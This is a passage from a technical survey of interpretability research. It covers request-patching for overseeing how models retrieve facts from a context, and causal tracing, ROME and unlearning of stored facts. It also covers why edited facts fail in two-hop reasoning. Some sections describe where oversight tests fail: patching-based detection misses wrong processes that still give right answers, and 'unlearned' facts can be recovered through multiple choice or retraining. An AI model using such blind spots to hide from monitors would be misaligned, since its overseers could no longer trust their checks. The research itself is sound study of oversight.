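| Model | Patched? | No distraction | English text | Russian text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
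| Pythia-410m | No | 97 | 0 | 84 |
| | Yes | 100 | 70.5 | 100 |
| Pythia-12b | No | 100 | 90.5 | 15.5 |
| | Yes | 98 | 89.5 | 97.5 |

The gains are large where the text had misled the model, and the losses elsewhere are at most 2 percentage points. The natural use would be answering the same question about many documents, such as finding the opening date in 10,000 local histories. The overseer could check one example carefully and then reuse the request from that example for all the others.

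But the overseer controls only the request. Variengien and Winsor call this partial supervision, because it doesn't ensure that the model reads the context correctly. Suppose someone adds the false sentence "The Veldan Bridge opened in 1947" to a local history. The request is still correct, so replacing it with a trusted copy won't stop the model from retrieving the false date.

#### Right answers from the wrong process

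In a longer version of the work from 2023, Variengien and Winsor also used patching to detect when a model wasn't following the question. They swapped states in both directions between the trusted prompt and an untrusted one. They flagged the untrusted prompt if either swap changed an answer, because a model following the right request should give the same answers after both swaps.

This worked well when the distracting text named the wrong city. They then changed the text to name the correct city, so that a model could be right either by reading the story or by following the distraction. These are the percentages of prompts flagged:

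| Model and distraction | Names the wrong city | Names the right city | No distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m, English text | 80 | 6 | 16 |
| Pythia-12b, Russian text | 94 | 36 | 6 |

The small model triggered fewer flags when the distraction named the right city than when there was no distraction. The large model triggered more, but it also triggered flags on 21% of prompts with a distraction that normally had no effect on it.

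An overseer most needs a test of the model's internals in this situation, because the answer gives no clue that anything is wrong. The researchers warn that the method may not be entirely to blame. They assumed that a distraction that controls the answer when it names the wrong city also controls it when it names the right one. That may be false, because the model could be using both sources.

### Newer models

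The models in these experiments (GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2) all date from 2023 or earlier, and the oversight test used one question on two of them. Request-patching worked at similar layers in Falcon models with and without training to follow instructions, which suggests it may work in later models too. But nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026.

*Represented but misread* (2026) used a related method, swapping internal states between base and fine-tuned versions of two newer open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, to find where the versions differed in how they handled a text. From layer 14 onwards, the difference lay entirely in the positions after the text, and swapping the states of the text had no effect. This is consistent with a model representing a text first and drawing on it later, but the experiment compared versions of a model and didn't mix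 one prompt's request with another's context.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced the last token's state on one prompt with its state on another, in Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1. One prompt was a question about the weather in Tokyo, which calls for a tool, and the other was a greeting. In the main comparison, the average effect of the swap was largest at the final layer, with no separate peak in the middle layers. The contrast was too simple to reveal such a peak, because the greeting gave the model nothing to retrieve.

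The same work notes that replacing a whole state also replaces everything that earlier layers put there, so the swap can't show where the model first computed something. This also applies to request-patching. In Pythia-2.8b, the mixed answer appeared suddenly between layers 14 and 15, but Variengien and Winsor think the model had worked out the request earlier, at the positions of the question's words, and then moved it to the last token.

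Current models also pose a problem that did not arise in the older experiments. Every ORION task requires the model to retrieve one item and give it as the next token. A model that reasons in writing may look up dozens of things before it answers, and each lookup has its own request. A single trusted prompt could determine the first request, but the overseer would need another way to know what the later ones should be.

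## Finding and changing stored facts in the weights

If a model recalls 1931 from its weights, an overseer has no source passage to remove and can't watch the model copy the date. With access to the weights, they could look for where the date is stored and test their guess by changing the weights there. *Knowledge editing* means changing a model's weights so that it states a different fact. Developers would like to use it to correct outdated facts. They would also like to use a related set of methods, called *unlearning*, to remove private or dangerous ones.

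### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". Here Beats Music is the subject, "is owned by" is the relation and Apple is the attribute. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. They describe recall in three steps:

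1. Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token.
2. Attention carries the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to pick out the right attribute and bring it to the last token.

Step 1 is *lookup* and step 3 is *extraction*. Both are part of retrieval, because the model hasn't yet inferred anything from the fact.

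To study lookup, the researchers translated the state at the subject's last token into words and took the 50 with the highest scores. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

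They then blocked the last token's attention to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, so the model seems to settle what it is looking for before it fetches the answer. (Variengien and Winsor found the same order when models retrieve from a context.)

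In 68.2% of the prompts, attention's output in at least one layer pointed most strongly to the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state before extraction, so the heads weren't just passing along the subject's most prominent attribute.

Lookup and extraction overlap, though. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% of those in GPT-J, an attention head's weights linked the subject to the attribute, so extraction heads also stored facts. Where facts are stored may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but that Qwen-based models concentrate facts more in attention.

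### Tracing a fact and overwriting it

A year before this account, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had looked for stored facts with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that starts from a damaged prompt:

1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save the model's internal states. The model answers "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject.
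3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved state, and measure how much of Seattle's probability returns.

effect = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP layers' contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

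#### The rank-one update

To test this conclusion, they built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that edits one weight matrix in one MLP layer. An MLP layer has two matrices. The first produces a vector k, the *key*, which depends on the subject. The second, W, turns the key into a *value*, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a memory that returns a value for each key, and edits W to replace one of those values.

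For the key, it averages the vectors that the layer produces at the subject's last token after 50 short random openings. For the new value v, it searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it takes the place of the layer's output. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle stays a tower. The new matrix is then

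W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, records which keys are common. The formula makes W′k exactly equal to v while changing the values of the sampled keys as little as possible overall.

A two-dimensional example shows what this does to other facts. Suppose the key for the Veldan Bridge is (1, 0), its old value is (2, 0), its new value is (0, 3), and C is the identity matrix. Then

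Λ = ((0, 3) − (2, 0)) / 1 = (−2, 3)

The value for any other key q changes by Λ multiplied by the overlap between q and (1, 0). If a neighbouring bridge has the key (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6 and its value shifts by 0.6 × (−2, 3) = (−1.2, 1.8), which is 60% of the change meant for the Veldan Bridge. A subject with the key (0, 1) has no overlap, so its value doesn't change.

C can reduce this spillover. If the sample text had contained the neighbour's key nine more times, the same formula would shift the neighbour by only about (−0.18, 0.27). But the subject at (0, 1), which didn't change before, would shift by about (1.28, −1.92). ROME protects common keys at the expense of rare ones, so an overseer who tests only well-known neighbours could miss the damage to obscure ones.

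#### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, as percentages of cases:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when rephrased | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
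| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested whose edits carried over to new wordings without doing much damage to what the model said about similar subjects. After ROME edited a fact about Curie, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy and astrophysics, as it had before. Two of the other methods caused the model to describe Millikan as a medical scientist too.

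The edits work in only one direction. Changing the location a model stores for the Space Needle doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Changing that completion takes a second edit.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, roughly the location causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts, but both results were averages over many facts.

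Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that editing a fact at the layer where tracing locates it generally works no better than editing it elsewhere, although it should if the model stores the fact there. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each at several layers. At most layers, the correlation between tracing a fact to that layer and editing it successfully there was close to zero. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13, meaning that edits worked very slightly worse on facts that tracing had placed there. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing layer 6 changed them.

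Knowing which layer the researchers had edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This can't fully explain the result, because tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added as much as 3 points when they trained the model to give the true answer to a noisy prompt, a task designed to resemble tracing.

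An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what several others contribute. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a mechanism in which a rank-one edit activates a dormant pathway through an MLP layer, whether or not that layer stored the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the objection from single facts to truthfulness. Earlier work had picked out 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as where it represents truth. Adding a simple correction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads mostly didn't, which looks like good evidence for the location. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, editing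 the random sets worked as well as editing the chosen heads. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of those edits each worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

The earlier comparison failed because it used a weak edit that happened to suit the chosen heads. So even a control with random locations can mislead unless the researcher looks for the best edit at each location.

#### Two replies

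Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds where information about a fact passes during a run, while editing finds where a change can alter the answer, so an accurate trace may not show the best place to edit. They don't dismiss tracing, which correctly picked out the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average.

This reply defends the tracing results, but it means that a successful edit doesn't confirm them. Another reply is that these experiments judged edits too leniently. The main score measured whether the model gave the new answer to the same prompt, and even the rephrased prompts kept the same basic format. If an edit covers up a fact instead of removing it, a different kind of question might bring back the old answer, and the location could then matter after all.

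### Editing lookup instead of extraction

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this second reply on more capable models (Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B). They compared two ways of deciding which parts of a model to edit.

*Output tracing* scores each component by its effect on the final answer. Examples are causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. The alternative is to look specifically for the lookup mechanism. Using 1,567 athletes and their sports, researchers trained a simple classifier at each layer to read the athlete's sport from the model's internal state. Accuracy rose steeply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so they chose the MLP layers in that range.

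CounterFact has too many possible answers for such a classifier, so they worked backwards. They first found the components that write directly to the answer (extraction), then the MLP layers that affect the answer mainly by feeding those components (lookup).

They then fine-tuned only the selected components to give new answers, while also training on other facts and ordinary text to limit side effects. The output-tracing, lookup and random selections had the same number of parameters.

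#### Asking in another format

Most selections of what to edit did about equally well on the training prompts, but they differed when the researchers turned the same questions into multiple choice. For 16 or 64 athletes with a newly assigned sport, editing the lookup layers made the models choose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than any other selection did. Editing these layers also did best on multiple-choice questions from CounterFact.

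In another test, the researchers tried to make a model forget the sport of every basketball player. The first two columns of results show how often it still gave the right sport for these players, so lower is better. MMLU is a broad exam, used here to check for general damage to the model.

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes' sports | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
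| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The attribution patching result is the clearest warning for an overseer. With the original prompt, the model seemed to have lost the facts about every player, but in multiple choice it still answered correctly for more than three-quarters of the players.

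Training the whole model, with no attempt to locate anything, came much closer to the lookup result than either tracing method did. So most of the difference in this table comes from output tracing doing badly. Targeting lookup still had an advantage, with fewer right answers in multiple choice and slightly less damage elsewhere. (A model with no idea would pick basketball about a quarter of the time, so 11% suggests that the training pushed these players towards other sports instead of leaving a blank.)

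#### Teaching the facts back

To test whether the old facts were still in the weights, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. One athlete's sport reveals little about another's, so a model that had lost the facts shouldn't recover the second half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of them, compared with about 20% for models given lookup edits.

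The full comparison is less striking, because training the whole model, all the MLP layers or random components also gave results competitive with lookup. The test was informative only for these individually edited athletes. When the edit covered a whole sport, the model recovered everything under every method, because a model that relearns half the basketball players also learns the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, the model recovered no more than 7% under any method.

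The researchers also ran classifiers on the edited models' internal states. After output-tracing edits, the classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, even though the model no longer gave it as its answer. After lookup edits, the original sport was much harder to detect and the new one appeared earlier. This is evidence that output tracing leaves the fact in place, but the test slightly favors the lookup edits because the researchers had used a similar classifier to choose which layers to edit. The multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have this problem.

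#### Why output tracing might leave the fact behind

Guo and colleagues' explanation follows from the steps of recall. Output tracing tends to select extraction components because they write directly to the answer and so have a large effect on it. Training those components changes how the model extracts the fact in one format. The early layers still add "basketball" to the residual stream, so the model can extract it in another format or after a little retraining. By contrast, an edit to lookup changes the information before any extraction component can use it.

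Their counts support this better for attribution patching than for causal tracing. For a set of 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected at least half of the extraction parameters and only 9% of the lookup parameters. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction parameters and 36% of the lookup parameters, so it didn't favour extraction there. The researchers do report that causal tracing picks up some lookup layers, especially in Gemma-2-9B.

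The results also don't show how well ROME works, because Guo and colleagues fine-tuned whole components. ROME instead makes a small edit to an MLP layer at the subject's last token, which is a lookup site in Geva and colleagues' account.

### Later tests with known locations

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so a failed edit could mean that location doesn't matter or that the researchers identified the wrong location. In two later studies, researchers avoided this problem by choosing where to put the facts.

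In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used facts about fictitious authors. They first trained a model on the facts it should keep. They then taught it the facts it should later forget, changing only a random 10% of the MLP-layer vectors thought to hold facts. Finally, they tried to remove those facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

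Using the true location made no detectable difference. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and keeping, none of the 16 comparisons came close to significance (the smallest p-value was 0.31). In a separate test on facts learned in the ordinary way, random vectors did better than those chosen by any of three published localization methods.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *LACUNA*. They gave models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the personal details of made-up people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and confined each group's details to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used AUROC to measure whether unlearning methods changed the right weights.

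The existing methods scored close to chance. The best, SimNPO, scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model, compared with 0.915 for an oracle method that was given the true location. Yet SimNPO removed the addresses from the model's answers nearly as well as the oracle did. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, was the least effective at forgetting, and stronger settings damaged the details it was supposed to keep almost as much as those it was supposed to remove.

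The researchers then trained the models on other people's details and asked for each forgotten address 200 times. The oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex, another method that tries to locate facts first, leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licences, though, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, even though it changed mostly the wrong weights.

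These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues measured what the models could produce straight after unlearning, when SimNPO also nearly matched the oracle. The oracle's clearest advantage came after further training, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. But the oracle used a different unlearning algorithm from the methods it beat, so its advantage may not come entirely from the location of the weights it changed. It would help to run the oracle's algorithm on an equally large set of the wrong weights and then repeat the attack.

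Neither study directly replicates Guo and colleagues' experiment, because neither selects lookup layers by their role in recall. Both also rely on an artificial kind of storage, whereas ordinary training can change every weight. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not store a fact in any one place.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) gives some support to carefully targeting which weights to change in models that handle images and text. It combines causal tracing with tests that move weights between models and measure interference. It finds that the MLP layers chosen this way are important for making a model forget particular people without harming its other knowledge.

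The model also affects how much damage an edit does. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and unlearning methods. With all three methods tested, models that represented different knowledge more separately gave a better balance between forgetting the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest. This fits the two-dimensional example, in which a neighbour with less overlap would have shifted less.

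### What an overseer can conclude from an edit

Suppose an overseer edits one MLP layer, and the model now dates the Veldan Bridge to 1947. This shows that the layer can control the answer to prompts like the ones tested. To show that the layer stored the date, the overseer would need to show that the best edits of the same size in other places work less well. Wang and Veitch's results suggest that those edits often work at least as well.

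The new answer also doesn't show that 1931 is gone. The overseer should ask in other formats, including multiple choice, and ask the question backwards (which bridge opened in 1931?). If they have edited many facts, they can teach the model some of the old ones again and see whether the rest return. These tests can prove that the old fact is still there but can't rule it out, because a different question or more training might still recover it. The overseer should also check whether the edit changed answers about other bridges, and whether it changed conclusions that depend on the date, since edits often fail to change answers that take several steps.

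Editing the weights, instead of the passage as in value substitution, might also help to tell whether a model is reading an answer or remembering it. If the edit changes the stored date to 1947 while passage A still gives 1931, a model that answers 1931 is probably reading.

An answer of 1947 would be harder to interpret, because edited facts can be much stronger than natural ones. Before the ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the true answer's probability was on average 4.8 percentage points higher than the false one's. Afterwards, the false answer's was 97.9 points higher. After an edit like that, a model that normally answers from the passage might answer from the edited fact instead. A fairer test would use an edit that makes the model about as confident in 1947 as it had been in 1931.

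Some facts may later need to be deleted. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining these facts to chosen weights during training, so that nobody has to search for them afterwards. Developers can also avoid the search by keeping such facts in a database outside the model.

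## Testing whether a changed fact is used in reasoning

An edited model may state the new fact when asked and still draw conclusions from the old one. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, illustrates this with an invented person, Lena Hart. Suppose a model's weights encode that Hart is a citizen of Norway, and a developer edits them so that the model answers "Japan" when asked for Hart's citizenship. An overseer then asks who the head of state is in Hart's country of citizenship.

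This is a *two-hop question* because it requires one fact to identify an entity (the country) and a second fact about that entity (its head of state). The country is the *bridge entity*, which the question describes but doesn't name. The model must use the country it retrieved to find the head of state, so the question tests whether the model uses the edited fact in its reasoning.

Testers usually tell the model to answer immediately, because if it first writes "Hart is a citizen of Japan", Japan is in its context and the rest of the question is no harder than a question about Japan.

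### The tests

The standard test, MQuAKE, has 3,000 sets of false facts, with questions that chain two to four facts. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used it to test ROME, which overwrites a fact by changing one weight matrix. After ROME's edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new fact 61.5% of the time when asked directly, but answered only 12.5% of the chained questions correctly. RippleEdits similarly tests whether an edit spreads to the facts that depend on it.

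In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) built a test from invented facts, so that no model could have seen the answers. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, hundreds of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing, and then asked questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. The models had learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer without writing it out. Balesni and colleagues first called this the *two-hop curse*.

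Llama 3 8B still beat chance when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when only one was invented. In the last case, for example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. It got about 20% of such questions right, compared with about 65% when the question named the real entity.

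#### Questions that an edit answers by accident

If Hart sings in a band called the Larks, an overseer could ask three questions after the edit:

| Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is Lena Hart a citizen of? | Japan | Whether the model states the new fact |
| Which country is the singer of the Larks a citizen of? | Japan | Mostly the same thing |
| Who is the head of state of Hart's country? | The emperor of Japan | Whether the model reasons from the new fact |

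The question about the Larks takes two hops, but its answer is "Japan", the word that training taught the model to produce. A model that has merely become too likely to output "Japan" will also get it right.

Most of MQuAKE's two-hop questions end in the edited word, including 241 of the 300 cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5-7B. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models answered 81–89% of such questions correctly, but only about 30% of the questions where the edited fact was the bridge. For Qwen2.5-7B, 81% on the 241 questions and 30% on the other 59 gives an overall score of 71%, which matches the score Shi reports and makes the edit look mostly successful.

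Shi therefore separately counted 213 questions in which an edited fact leads to an unedited one. The answer to these *bridge questions* is never the edited word.

### Why the new fact gets lost

The model may have had no practice using the new fact. CaKE, an editing method from 2025, tries to fix this by having another language model write multi-step practice questions for each edit. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL answered 40.5% of MQuAKE's chained questions when edited with CaKE, against 25.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. But that total includes chains that end in the edited word. On Shi's bridge questions, CaKE scored 27–34% and fine-tuning scored 30%. CaKE's gains came entirely from questions whose answers were already in its practice text.

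Zhao and colleagues also did better than CaKE without practice questions. They found the parts of the model active in multi-step recall and trained only those parts on the new fact, which raised the score on GPT-2 XL to 49.0%. This total also mixes the two kinds of question, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning.

#### Arriving too late

Alternatively, the model may work out "Japan" too late to use it. If it does so in layer 20 but looks up heads of state in layer 10, the country isn't yet available for the lookup. Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024. According to Shi, they could correct some wrong answers by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one.

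Balesni and colleagues tested the effect of storage order directly. They trained the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12–24, so that the first lookup could come before the second. The model still performed at about chance level. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order anyway, so bad ordering alone would leave accuracy near 50%, well above what they saw.

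#### Stored where the reasoning doesn't read

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) call the failure the *Knowing–Using Gap* in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly didn't know. One pair of facts was that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets it. They tested this pair by asking which drug targets the genes that embryos express.

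The models recalled 97–99.8% of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5–18% of the chained questions. They correctly answered 77–98% of questions that asked what two entities had in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. Training had already taught the models to give that protein as the answer for each drug, so this is another case where it helps that the answer is a word the model was trained to produce.

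The researchers then used *self-patching*, a form of activation patching that needs only one prompt. They copied the model's internal state for the entity named in the question from one layer to another. This adds no information to the model, yet the share of correct chained answers rose to 18–54%. For Qwen2.5-7B on the biomedical facts, it rose from 12% to 50%. Copying in a state from an unrelated fact instead gave 19%, and letting the model write out its reasoning gave 39%. The patched scores come from the most effective layers, so they show how much an ideal patch could recover.

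The best patches moved states into the middle layers, from either early or late ones. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the information arrives too late, since some of it was there early and the middle layers still didn't use it. They also repeated the scan during training. After the model had memorised a fact, its usable form gradually spread to more layers. Sometimes it reached the layers where it was needed, and the model began to answer correctly. In other cases it stopped spreading before that, probably because a model that already gives the trained answer has almost no error left to learn from.

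As a remedy, Dai and colleagues train a middle layer to resemble a later one. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions for two Qwen models and improved it by about a fifth for two Llama models. In Shi's tests, however, the same method scored 11–25% on bridge questions, worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The tests differed because Dai and colleagues chained two new facts, while Shi chained a new fact to an old one.

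#### Stored in the wrong form

Balesni and colleagues suggested that the problem might be the form of the bridge rather than its location. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, the model needs "Hay" as an input, and the internal state that makes it output a name may not be one it can use to look up facts. The problem disappears when the model writes out its reasoning, because it can then read the name it has just written.

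Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a related problem in a small transformer that they trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model could chain a new pair of facts if it had been trained to use the second fact in other chains, but it always failed if it had seen the second fact only on its own. They attribute this to the lower layers finding the answer to single-fact questions, so that the upper layers learn to pass the answer on and never learn to retrieve facts themselves.

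This may explain why Balesni and colleagues found, to their surprise, that models could chain an invented fact to a real one but not to another invented one. Unlike an invented fact about Hay, a real fact about Scala has probably appeared in many contexts during training, including some where the model had to work out that the subject was Scala. If so, practice does matter, but for the fact that comes after the bridge, whereas CaKE's practice concentrates on the edited fact.

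### Writing a fact so that the model can use it

Shi argues that edited models can still reason and that the edit itself causes their failures on bridge questions. After fine-tuning, the three models recalled the edited facts 97–100% of the time, and before editing they had known 86–91% of the facts that came next in the chains. Yet they answered only about 30% of the 213 bridge questions, compared with 51–54% of the same chains with their original facts.

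The wrong answers fit this account. In 25–56% of their errors, models edited with fine-tuning or CaKE answered with the bridge itself. For example, after an edit made the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, a model gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country. In other errors, models reasoned from the old fact. A model that had learned that gelato comes from Portugal still named Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin.

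#### Replacing the bridge

Shi checked the explanation by changing only the model's internal state at the bridge:

1. Give the original model the sentence "This is about Japan" and save its state at the word "Japan".
2. Give the edited model the bridge question as an unfinished sentence, such as "The head of state of the country Lena Hart is a citizen of is".
3. Replace the state at the end of the phrase that describes the country with the saved one, and let the model finish.

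The edited models scored 21–28% on these unfinished sentences before the replacement. The replacement raised this to 54–55% on Qwen2.5-7B, 45–51% on Qwen3-8B and 35–45% on Llama-3-8B. The original models, with their original facts, scored 51%, 45% and 43% respectively. Replacing the state with one for the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. So the edited models could still get from Japan to its head of state once they had a usable representation of Japan.

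In the original models, a replacement worked in the early and middle layers but failed in the late ones, so a bridge can arrive too late to be used. After fine-tuning, lateness wasn't the whole problem, because the state at the bridge came no closer to the new entity at any of the layers that Shi identified as reading it. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, it was still closer to the old entity in 62% of the questions.

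#### The added loss

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the description of the bridge to look, inside the model, like the name of the new entity:

L = L_LM + w × (L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

L_LM is the ordinary training loss for stating the new fact. The vector h is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan". L_read is small when h and e match. For example, if e were (3, 4) and h were (3, 2), L_read would be 4/25 = 0.16. On the test questions with Qwen2.5, the median L_read was also 0.16 with LEGIBLE, compared with 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning.

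L_keep applies the same kind of penalty to three other people, to keep their citizenships unchanged. Shi set the weight w to 3.

Both vectors come from the layer where the model finishes using the bridge. To find this layer, Shi stopped all later positions from attending to the bridge from a given layer onwards, and chose the earliest layer at which the original model kept at least 90% of its correct answers. Training used no two-hop questions, and the model wrote its own descriptions of the bridge.

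These are the percentages of bridge questions each model answered correctly. AlphaEdit is the method derived from ROME that did badly at removing personal details.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

The scoring is lenient because it accepts the right answer anywhere in the first ten tokens and gives each model two phrasings to try. When Shi also rejected answers that named the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE fell to 45–53% and the original facts to 30–37%, so LEGIBLE still scored higher.

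LEGIBLE also did better than fine-tuning on the other two tests. On the bridge questions in RippleEdits, it scored 49–63%, against 26–30% for fine-tuning. On Balesni and colleagues' questions that combine an invented fact with a real one, it scored 41% on Qwen2.5, against 11% for fine-tuning, and 49% on Llama, against 17%. Shi didn't test LEGIBLE on Balesni and colleagues' harder case, in which both facts are invented.

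Oddly, a new fact works better than the ones the model learned in its original training. Shi thinks the original facts have a milder form of the same fault. Shi also used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5 already knew, without changing them. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89% on two-hop questions whose second fact was of a kind absent from the training. Fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered accuracy to 57%.

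#### How strong the evidence is

The best support comes from an experiment that changed only the target e. Accuracy was 22–23% when Shi trained the bridge to match the vector that makes the model *output* "Japan", and 15–23% when Shi trained it to match an unrelated entity. So training that layer or adding a penalty doesn't alone explain the gain.

Fine-tuning and CaKE, which don't target the bridge, also provide evidence. After either method, the bridge in some questions resembled the new entity more than the old one through most of the layers that read the bridge. The models answered 36–45% of those questions correctly, compared with 14–24% of the rest.

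However, a model edited with AlphaEdit answered bridge questions almost as well as the original, so the two-hop curse seems to come mainly from fine-tuning rather than from editing in general. Shi attributes AlphaEdit's success to its writing to the early layers where the model keeps its own facts. AlphaEdit has the opposite weakness, because its edit depends on the question naming the edited subject. If a developer used it to change Japan's head of state, the model would probably miss the change in a question that referred to Japan only as "Lena Hart's country". AlphaEdit scored 2–12% on such questions.

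LEGIBLE's side effects are more of a worry. After it changed one fact, such as a person's citizenship, the models were still right about only 46–66% of the similar facts they had known, such as other people's citizenships. Fine-tuning preserved fewer of these facts (26–42%), but AlphaEdit preserved far more (93–99%).

All these questions also contain a phrase that describes the bridge, and LEGIBLE acts at that phrase. Training on the same phrase doesn't seem to matter, since LEGIBLE did about as well on the three-quarters of questions whose phrase wasn't used in training. Shi's results don't cover questions that lack such a phrase. For example, no part of "Does Lena Hart need a visa to enter Japan?" stands for her country of citizenship.

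### How well current models chain facts without writing

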